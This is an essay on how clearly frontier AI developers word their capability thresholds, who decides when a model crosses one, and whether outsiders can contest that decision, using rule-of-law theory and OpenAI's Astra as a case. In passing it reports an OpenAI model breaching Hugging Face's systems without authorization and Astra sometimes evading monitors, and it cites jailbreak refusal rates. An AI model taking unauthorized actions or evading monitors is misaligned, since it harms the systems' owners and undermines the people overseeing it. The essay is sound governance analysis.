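# Legal certainty and contestability of the capability thresholds AI developers set for themselves

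## What capability thresholds are and who controls them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models, those at or near the limit of what AI can do. These risks include a model helping a small group build a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability. The developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. Safeguards include limits on what users can get the model to do, security against theft of the model, and measures to control the model's own behavior.

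The promise has the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further", which people in the field call an if-then commitment. Its trigger is the exact wording and evidence that bring it into force. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly simple example. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

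### One commitment from start to finish

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical cybersecurity threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra, and published enough along the way for outsiders to follow the steps.

Setting a threshold starts with a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two pathways. Malicious people could use the model to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take unauthorized actions without a malicious user. The second had happened weeks earlier, when another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.

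The threshold follows from the threat model. A model is at Critical if it can do either of two things: (1) find and build, without human help, working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or (2) invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

In evaluation, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, OpenAI saw the model discover and use two unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's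 protective sandbox, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

The threshold is separate from these tests. Its wording refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert assessments in OpenAI's announcement covered one browser and one operating system. Someone has to decide whether such evidence meets the threshold, and that decision is called a determination.

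OpenAI determined in two stages that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. Ruling out a capability means finding that a model is below the threshold, and a developer that cannot do so may treat the model as if it had crossed it. OpenAI did this. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor all of the model's agentic use, in which the model acts through tools. On September 1, it announced its conclusion that Astra meets the threshold.

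An outsider cannot neatly separate how much of the slowdown the if-then commitment required from how much OpenAI chose after an accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August 18, attributes the slower pace to both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra evidence. OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks, and the September announcement ties that pause to the breach alone.

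OpenAI then put safeguards in place. In tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can halt suspicious activity and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

The last step is deciding whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If Astra's safeguards had fallen short, the framework would have required OpenAI to hold the model back until they improved. The company judged them sufficient in the same post that announced Astra had crossed the threshold, and released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors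 when testers pushed it to. The company still judged the release acceptable, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. That judgment may well have been right, but OpenAI released the full system card, which reports the developer's tests, together with the model, so the wider public could examine the evidence only after the decision.

### Why capability is the trigger

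Developers could instead have used computing power as the trigger, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and two people who count it should get roughly the same number. Some legal rules use it for that reason. OpenAI wrote a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with such rules. It depends on legal compute thresholds, and OpenAI notes in it that its Preparedness Framework does not.

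Computing power tracks danger only loosely. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows why. It imagines a period in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so that the effective increase is 3 × 3 = 9. Counting only computing power would miss the gain in efficiency. Developers also improve models after the main training run. Anthropic's 2024 version used computing power only to help decide when to reassess a model. The company would repeat its full assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (which includes efficiency gains) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, and its response would depend on the model's capabilities.

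The other candidate is estimated risk, the likelihood and size of the harm. This is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how well society's defenses would hold and what other tools the attackers have. A developer can test a model's capabilities in-house, at least in part, but few of these other factors.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes Google DeepMind's method for setting thresholds. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one. On this reading, a threshold is a necessary condition for the harm. If the threat model is right, a model below the threshold cannot follow the path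 to harm, so nobody needs to estimate how many attackers there are. The threshold offers no protection against paths the threat model misses.

Microsoft gives a more practical reason for describing capabilities in words rather than numbers. METR's survey quotes the company as saying that qualitative thresholds leave it flexibility while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, instead rely heavily on numerical test scores.

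Some capability thresholds also partly measure risk, because they take into account the state of the world as well as the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta counts only what a model would "uniquely" enable. Anthropic has gone further toward assessing risk directly since February 2026. It still lists capability thresholds, but it now puts more weight on periodic Risk Reports, in which it argues that the benefits justify the overall risk.

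### Where the frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy on September 19 of that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI followed on December 18, 2023 with a beta version of its framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

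Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing frameworks, and four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now also refer to such frameworks.

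METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Only three of METR's nine common elements appear in all twelve: safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a provision for updating the policy. Every company therefore kept the power to change its own policy.

The three frameworks that matter most in what follows stand as shown here.

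| Developer | Framework | Version and date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | In effect since that date |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | In use; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, September 2025 | The version in METR's December 2025 survey |

OpenAI told reporters on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the document that defines its capability levels, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, which had been hypothetical when the document was written. It was still using the old categories three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, has separate chapters on the High and Critical levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI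 rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, while a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below High for self-improvement.

### One company in five roles

In most legal systems, separate bodies write the rules, investigate breaches and judge cases, and a judge who stands to gain from the result steps aside. Under a frontier safety framework, one company holds all three roles. The developer writes the threshold, tests the model, decides whether the model has reached the threshold, and can change the text. It also stands to gain from the result, because it earns money and gets ahead of its rivals when it releases a model, and forgoes both when it waits.

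| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; Board approves | OpenAI; its Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models | Google DeepMind |
| Fact-finder | In-house experts | In-house evaluators, with some outside testers | In-house evaluators |
| Judge | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
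| Amender | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; Board approves, consulting the Trust | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Beneficiary | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy. The officer's duties in the policy include proposing changes to it, approving decisions about models under it, deciding what it means and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who appoint some of its directors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group is a committee of staff, and a committee of the Board oversees the process.

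There is some meaningful separation within each company. At Anthropic, the Board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already create. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. But some of the outside checks depend on the company's own findings. Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders might want to check that conclusion most, but it also determines whether they can, unless the Trust asks for a review on its own initiative.

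Outsiders can also influence the facts a company considers without having a say in its judgment. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The testing affected a safeguard, but it depended on OpenAI, which gave SecureBio access three weeks before launch. OpenAI also decides who does its internal testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

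A company that holds all five roles will not necessarily abuse them. Developers have the first access to their models and often know best how to test them, and in August 2026 OpenAI accepted delays and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A company that only wanted a quick release would be unlikely to announce that it could not rule out its own highest threshold. But outsiders have to take good and bad decisions alike on trust. Anthropic does not defend the arrangement as permanent, and writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are good enough.

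## Choosing the standard: rule-of-law criteria and whether they fit a private policy

Experts disagree about whether a framework's thresholds sit at the right level of danger, and each new model changes the evidence. A framework can also be judged by whether people can tell if the developer is following rules or doing as it pleases. Philosophers and courts have spent much longer on that question about people in power, and developed the ideal of the rule of law in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), its basic demand is that people in authority act within well-established public norms rather than in an "arbitrary, ad hoc, or purely discretionary ...".

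Three criteria from this tradition are relevant to capability thresholds. Legal certainty means that rules are clear, public and stable enough for people to foresee how the decision-maker will apply them. Non-arbitrariness means that decisions rest on stated reasons and relevant evidence, treat like cases alike and do not simply serve the decision-maker's interest. Contestability means that affected outsiders can obtain the evidence behind a decision, challenge it before someone independent and get a remedy.

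### What philosophers ask of rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes an inept king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Rex (1) decides every case ad hoc instead of making rules, (2) keeps his rules secret, (3) legislates retroactively, (4) writes rules nobody can understand, (5) contradicts himself, (6) demands the impossible, (7) changes the rules so often that people cannot plan around them, and (8) ignores his own rules when deciding cases. The matching requirements are that rules be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and stable, and that officials apply them as announced.

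That last requirement, congruence, matters most for a frontier safety framework. Citizens use ordinary laws to learn what they must do, and officials use them to learn how to respond when citizens disobey. A framework mainly instructs the developer's own staff, so the company applies the rules that bind it. Retroactivity also takes a different form. Rex wrongs his subjects by punishing them for acts that were lawful at the time, whereas a developer could look at a model's test results and then move the threshold so that the model stays below it.

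The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew up a similar list that included procedural items such as independent courts. *A Conversation on the Rule of Law* (2025) quotes his minimum requirement for law, which "must be capable of guiding behaviour, however inefficiently". A threshold would fail even that minimum if no test result could ever settle whether a model had reached it. Raz also compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which serves bad ends as well as good ones. The criteria therefore cannot establish that a threshold is set at the right level. A developer could publish a clear and stable threshold, apply it faithfully, let independent judges review every decision, and still have set it far too high.

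Raz later took a more favorable view of the rule of law. *Lost Virtue* (2018), a post on the legal blog Double Aspect, quotes his conclusion that the rule of law tends to ensure that a government acts with the "manifest intention" of serving the governed, and that honest mistakes do not violate it. By that test, a developer's determination is not arbitrary merely because it turns out to be wrong. It matters more whether outsiders can see that the developer was trying to determine whether its model had reached the threshold.

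Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, puts more weight on procedure. Typical demands include a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a chance to question witnesses, and reasons that respond to the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who called the US prison at Guantanamo Bay a legal "black hole" were worried about the lack of such procedures. Waldron grounds these demands in dignity. He argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view on how the rule applies.

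This argument applies only in part. When OpenAI decided whether Astra had crossed a threshold, nobody was accused of anything. The outsiders with the most at stake were people whom an attack using the model might harm, and they were more like neighbors objecting to a chemical plant than a prisoner demanding a trial. These outsiders may have evidence about the risk, which is a good reason to hear them but probably not to give each of them a lawyer.

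Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a stronger argument for contestability. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if, like a slave's kind master, they never do. Power is arbitrary unless its holders have to take account of the interests of the people subject to it, and Pettit relies on the constant possibility of challenge to make them do so. A challenger needs a basis (reasons that the decider has given and others can dispute), a channel for raising the dispute and a forum that will hear it properly. On this view, a developer that judges its own thresholds conscientiously still holds arbitrary power if nobody outside could make it do so. The argument fits developers imperfectly, because Pettit has deliberate interference with people's choices in mind, whereas a developer that releases a risky model exposes people to a chance of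 harm.

### How much precision courts expect

In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights considered how certain a rule must be to count as law. An order had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, and the newspaper argued that the English law of contempt of court was too uncertain. The court held that people must have adequate access to a rule and be able to foresee the consequences of an action "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with expert advice if they need it. It accepted that absolute certainty is unattainable and found that contempt law met the test, although the United Kingdom lost the case on other grounds.

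In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the US Supreme Court gave three objections to vague laws. They trap innocent people who had no fair warning. They leave policy decisions to police, judges and juries, who may then apply the law in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. And they make people avoid lawful speech for fear of crossing an unclear line. A demonstrator outside a school had challenged a city ban on noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes. The Court upheld the ban because the normal activities of a school made those words clear enough.

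The worry about delegation applies best to capability thresholds, because vague wording leaves the real decision to whoever applies it, and under a framework that is the developer. Fair warning protects the party that a rule binds, which here is also the developer. It could become a defense if a state tried to punish a company for breaching its own policy. The reason the Rockford ban survived is also useful here, since a loose word such as "many" in OpenAI's Critical threshold is easier to apply if the company has explained what harm the threshold should prevent.

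Some vagueness will remain however carefully a company writes. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this the open texture of language. His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but a bicycle or a toy car falls in what he called the penumbra, where somebody has to decide whether the rule applies. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot prevent this because they do not know all the facts that will arise and have not fully settled what they want. Both reasons apply unusually strongly to a company describing an ability that no model yet has.

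Louis Kaplow's economic analysis *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as one of timing. With a rule, such as a numerical speed limit, the lawmaker works out the content before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge works out much of the content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more each time someone has to follow or apply them. Rules therefore tend to be cheaper when the same situation recurs often, and standards when situations are rare and varied.

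Capability thresholds seem suited to standards on this account, since each developer makes few determinations and its models differ. But Kaplow's comparison assumes that a court or agency will supply the missing content later. Under a framework, the developer supplies it, so the company avoids the work of precise drafting and outsiders never get an independent ruling. A capability threshold also has to work before harm occurs, whereas a court can decide what speed was reasonable after a crash.

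### The objection that a company binds only itself

Most rule-of-law theory developed around the state, which can fine and imprison people whether or not they agree. A developer that publishes a framework voluntarily limits its own freedom and coerces nobody. In *Googling the equivalence of private arbitrary power and state arbitrary power*, Burgess (2021) argues on theoretical grounds that the rule of law, as usually defined, does not concern private relationships at all.

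The objection also has support within the rule-of-law tradition. The usual presumption is that private persons may do whatever the law does not forbid, while officials may do only what the law authorizes. Asking a developer to justify each decision about its own product treats it like an official. Fuller also accepted that general rules do not suit every task of governing and that some tasks call for "managerial direction". A framework is partly managerial direction, since a company's leaders use it to instruct their safety staff. In practice, companies also have a reason to promise less if critics hold every voluntary promise to the standard of a statute.

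Fuller's definition of law slightly supports applying the criteria to a private policy, because it does not mention the state. The website of Lon L. Fuller's estate quotes him as defining law as "the enterprise of subjecting human conduct to the governance of rules". He also counted the internal rules of labor unions, clubs, churches and universities as small legal systems. But rules can be called law even if the people who make them owe outsiders nothing, so the case for applying the criteria has to rest on what outsiders have at stake.

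People outside the company bear some of the risk when a developer sets its own thresholds. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, patients may be harmed even though they never agreed to the developer's judgment about the odds. Krygier (2023), in *The ideal of the rule of law and private power*, argues that if the rule of law exists to prevent arbitrary power, the source of that power should not matter, and that the threat often comes from outside government. Tamanaha (2024), reviewing a book by the philosopher Gerald Postema, quotes a similar statement of the ideal's aim, that members of a society be "secured against the arbitrary exercise of power".

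This reply shows that somebody should constrain the developer, but not that the constraint has to come from the developer's own policy. Carmakers and chemical companies also put third parties at risk, and societies mostly deal with that through regulation and lawsuits, not by checking whether a company's safety manual meets Fuller's criteria. The argument is stronger where regulation is thin and the company's policy is the main safeguard.

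People outside the company also rely on its promise. Sixteen companies made their commitments at an intergovernmental summit, and employees, customers and investors may act on what a framework says. *Digital constitutionalism* (Suzor, 2016) offers a precedent for holding private policies to rule-of-law values. Suzor examined the terms of service of 15 social media platforms, asking among other things whether their governance of users was transparent, stable and fairly enforced, and found that they performed poorly. Contract law was little help, since an unhappy user's main option under it is to leave the platform.

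Suzor also describes how Facebook promised in 2009 that users could vote on changes to its terms, with a binding result if more than 30% of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed ending binding votes and changing its privacy policy. Of the 668,872 people who voted, 88% opposed the proposals, but Facebook had more than a billion registered users, so turnout was far below 30%. Facebook followed its rule in going ahead with the changes, even though the rule gave users almost no protection.

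Reliance is a reason to expect legal certainty from a company, because a company that invites trust should make clear promises and keep them. But every framework in METR's survey allows for amendments, so a careful reader can rely only on the current version, and only until it is replaced. The public is also in a weaker position than Facebook's users, because people who never used a model cannot escape its risks by closing an account.

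Where a statute requires a developer to follow its published framework, the objection is much weaker, because the state can coerce the company. The extent depends on which document the statute covers. OpenAI's compliance document is separate from its *Preparedness Framework*, so a duty to follow the first need not extend to the second. The company may also still choose the wording that the state enforces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that a government drafting the rules it governs by fits poorly with the rule-of-law ideal, and the same is true of a regulated company drafting the rules it must follow.

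The criteria therefore apply to a private framework, but some apply more strongly than others. Once a company invites others to rely on its framework, the case for publishing rules and following them is strong. The case for an independent hearing depends more on how much risk outsiders bear and how few other protections they have. Neither requires a developer to give up discretion. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued in 1969 that modern government cannot do without discretion and should instead authorize and structure it properly, which is also a realistic aim for a company.

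### Principles while the science is young

An old argument against rule-based government is that rules are too rigid for human affairs. Plato thought the focused judgment of an expert ruler was superior, and that rules were a distant second-best for people who cannot find or trust such a ruler. Developers can make a respectable version of this argument, because they know their models better than anyone and a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong test or the wrong danger by 2026.

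Governments face the same difficulty when they write law for AI developers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mostly with high-level principles, such as that frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure", and move toward specific rules over time. Specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Lawmakers can write a principle before they know what good practice looks like and leave the details to developers, who are more likely to have the expertise.

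Their contrasting example is the US manual on laboratory biosafety, which even specifies where to put handwashing sinks. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the manual's Biosafety Levels. Laboratories have had a long time to learn how to contain germs, but many safety practices for frontier AI are still new, so a company that adopts the manual's structure cannot yet be as specific.

This is a serious argument for loosely worded thresholds, but it comes with conditions. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to oversee closely how developers comply with the principles, and governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. They state seven assumptions:

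- Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

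If these assumptions fail, they add, heavier use of rules might be better. They pair principles with oversight because of the mismatch of incentives. A company that writes a principle for itself and then assesses its own compliance has the flexibility of a principle without the outside oversight. By the same reasoning, thresholds should become less vague as a field matures. By 2026 testers could watch a model break out of a browser's sandbox, so developers perhaps have less excuse for loose wording in cybersecurity than in newer areas such as AI self-improvement.

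### When a precise threshold stops tracking the risk

Precise rules can also miss their purpose, because rule-makers often use a proxy, something easy to check that stands in for what they care about. Winter and Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law and AI in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, call a rule misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. Some mismatch is normal. A 55-mile-per-hour limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, yet it is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". The mismatch becomes a problem when it grows or someone exploits it.

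In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit". Soviet engineers developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit. Winter and Bullock explain that these missiles did not violate the treaty, although they would have let the Soviet Union strike from space and evade American early warning. The gap was easy to find because the two countries had chosen a definite term.

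Technological progress can also make a numerical threshold obsolete without anyone trying to cheat. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer controlled much. According to Winter and Bullock, the government kept the measure until 2006, and for nearly seven years the controls bore little relation to their purpose.

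Capability thresholds rest on a chain of proxies. Schuett and colleagues point out that computing power is only a proxy for capability, and capability is only a proxy for risk. A developer adds another proxy when it uses test scores to judge capability, and those scores become less reliable as companies compete on the tests. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser 2026) describes development pipelines organized around benchmarks and safety audits, and argues that such measures degrade under this pressure. The usual response is to build a better test. Gasser accepts that this is useful, but it treats each failure as a local technical problem. When OpenAI suspected that the answers to ExploitBench had leaked, it built new tests for Astra, and they were informative. If its framework had used a fixed ExploitBench score as the trigger, the company would have had to either follow a score it distrusted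 or depart from its own framework.

Misspecification matters for legal certainty as well as for safety. Once a proxy no longer tracks what it was meant to measure, a developer may not be able to keep the rule stable, apply it as written and serve its purpose all at once. Winter and Bullock recommend stating a rule's purpose and reviewing the rule often, which also helps in redrafting a threshold. If the company has stated the purpose, an outsider can at least tell whether a revision serves that purpose or backs away from it.

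### Whose certainty matters

People often call a policy "clear" or "vague" without saying to whom. A developer's employees may find a framework clear when outsiders do not, because employees can ask the author what a phrase means. Employees also need instructions they can follow under time pressure, and an internal manual may serve them better than the published text.

Rivals want to predict what the company will do because it affects their own decisions, especially where a framework has a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has proceeded without comparable ones. If one company cannot tell whether another has kept to its thresholds, uncertainty about the other's framework makes its own less certain too. Rivals are also expert readers, but their certainty is a poor guide to the public interest, since two companies could predict each other perfectly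 and both be reckless.

Regulators need evidence as well as clear wording to check a company's claim. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes a mismatch between the vocabulary of lawyers and that of AI safety researchers, who think about how systems fail and how to test them. As a result, regulators often cannot substantively challenge what providers say about themselves. A threshold can therefore be precise to an engineer even though a regulator cannot contest the company's claim about whether a model has reached it.

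Members of the public will seldom read a framework, and few could judge an exploit test, but their certainty still matters. Much ordinary law is technical too, and people manage because independent professionals can explain it to them reliably. The European court's allowance for "appropriate advice" supports the same approach. A sensible test is therefore whether independent experts can work out what the text requires from the published framework and evidence, without access to the company's private deliberations. Journalists, regulators and the public can then learn the requirements from those experts, whereas they would have no useful certainty if only insiders could work them out.

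### The eight questions

The criteria reduce to eight questions that this reader could ask of any framework. Most of the first five come from Fuller's list. His demand for consistency falls under the second question, since readers cannot agree on how to apply provisions that conflict. His demand for generality falls under the sixth, because a rule written for one model does not treat like cases alike.

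| Question | Where it comes from | Example of a poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the rule published? | Fuller; *Sunday Times* | The company announces a threshold but keeps its definition internal |
| 2. Would two informed readers apply it alike? | Fuller; *Sunday Times*; *Grayned* | Experts agree on the evidence and still disagree on whether the model has crossed |
| 3. Is the consequence specified and achievable? | Fuller; *Sunday Times* | The company promises "appropriate" safeguards, or ones nobody can build |
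| 4. Is it stable and prospective? | Fuller; Raz | The company redefines the threshold after seeing a model's results |
| 5. Is it applied as written? | Fuller | The company relies on a condition that does not appear in the text |
| 6. Are reasons given and like cases treated alike? | Waldron; *Grayned* | Two models with similar results get different safeguards without explanation |
| 7. Is the decider independent of the benefit? | Raz; Waldron | The executive who wants to launch also decides whether the company may |
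| 8. Can an outsider get evidence, a hearing and a remedy? | Pettit; Waldron | Critics can send an email, and nothing has to happen next |

The first five questions mainly test legal certainty, the next two non-arbitrariness and the last contestability. A framework can do well on some and badly on others, and adding up the answers would be a mistake, because seven good answers might not make up for one bad one. For example, a clear threshold gives outsiders little protection if they cannot see the evidence. Organizations already rank countries on how well they observe the rule of law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their methods "contentious at best".

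Doing better on one of these questions can also mean doing worse on another. A developer that replaces a failing test improves the threshold but makes it less stable. Specifying exactly which results count helps two informed readers reach the same conclusion, but it also helps anyone who wants to train a model to stay just below the threshold. Publishing the evidence for a biological or cyber threshold could help attackers, so the right answer to the last question may sometimes be a hearing before a vetted expert who can see the unpublished evidence.

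## Reading the trigger: how clearly the thresholds are worded

The second of the eight questions, whether two informed readers would apply the threshold the same way, depends most on wording. If two readers with the published text and the same test results still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, the company has to decide by a judgment that the text does not supply, and outsiders have little basis for predicting the decision.

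### The wording side by side

The table below compares the thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy with the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Make a regulated biological agent from start to finish "without human intervention" |
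| New biological or chemical weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | None | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
| Cyberattacks | None | "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Automated AI research | "double the rate of progress", or replace all the company's researchers | Like a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | A new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time" it took in 2024 |

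Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a reader cannot tell what level of hacking ability would call for stronger safeguards. It does have a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, which OpenAI's three areas lack.

Anthropic and OpenAI can set very different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires the pace of progress to double, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires it to be five times as fast for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 made in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A developer whose pace had tripled would therefore exceed Anthropic's figure but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI also counts a "superhuman research-scientist agent" as Critical, whatever the pace.

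The other developers in METR's December 2025 survey word their thresholds differently. Meta's test of what a model would "uniquely" enable depends on what other tools exist, though it looks strict. If a rival releases an equally capable model, Meta's model could drop below the threshold without having changed. Google DeepMind looks for the minimum capabilities that a path to harm requires, which gives outsiders something more definite to dispute, provided they can see which path the company has in mind. Microsoft prefers qualitative descriptions, while xAI relies on test scores.

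### Numbers, expert terms and evaluative words

Some terms in these clauses are quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as OpenAI's one-fifth and Anthropic's condition that models could replace its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of theirs. Specialists could apply many other terms fairly consistently without measuring anything. Security researchers mostly agree on what a zero-day exploit is, and a manager at an AI company has a reasonable idea of what a mid-career research engineer can do. But two specialists who agree on all the facts can still disagree about evaluative words such as "meaningful", "significantly", "serious" and "reasonably", because applying them means deciding how much is enough.

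Most thresholds put precise terms around an evaluative one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, limits the harm to known threats, and compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. These details help, but readers still have to decide whether an improvement is "meaningful". If a trial found that 10% of novices completed a difficult laboratory task with the 2021 tools and 15% completed it with the model, one reader may consider the five-percentage-point improvement meaningful because many people could try. Another may disagree because completing a laboratory task is much less than building a weapon.

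The fixed year in that clause is valuable because without it, a company could compare each model with whatever was available at the time, and a long series of small improvements might never add up to a crossing. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the time before frontier AI, because it tracks harms that people could not cause with the tools that existed then. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new biological and chemical weapons. A fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time, however, because the comparison group has to work without the newer tools that everyone else is using.

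Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also shows how a company can replace an evaluative word with something experts could investigate. Until May 2026, as in version 3.1, the threshold covered models able to "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now covers models that a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, could use to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote suggests that "small" means hundreds. Experts could still disagree about whether a model "functionally" substitutes for such a specialist, but they would be addressing the same question and could consult the specialists.

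The redraft changed the threshold's substance as well as its clarity. The old text required potential damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the new one requires consequences "comparable to or worse than" it. The new threshold therefore covers some weapons that the old one left out, though its test of what the model contributes is arguably stricter. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat model better, and it may have succeeded. But because nobody knows exactly where a vague threshold lies, it is difficult to make one precise without also moving it.

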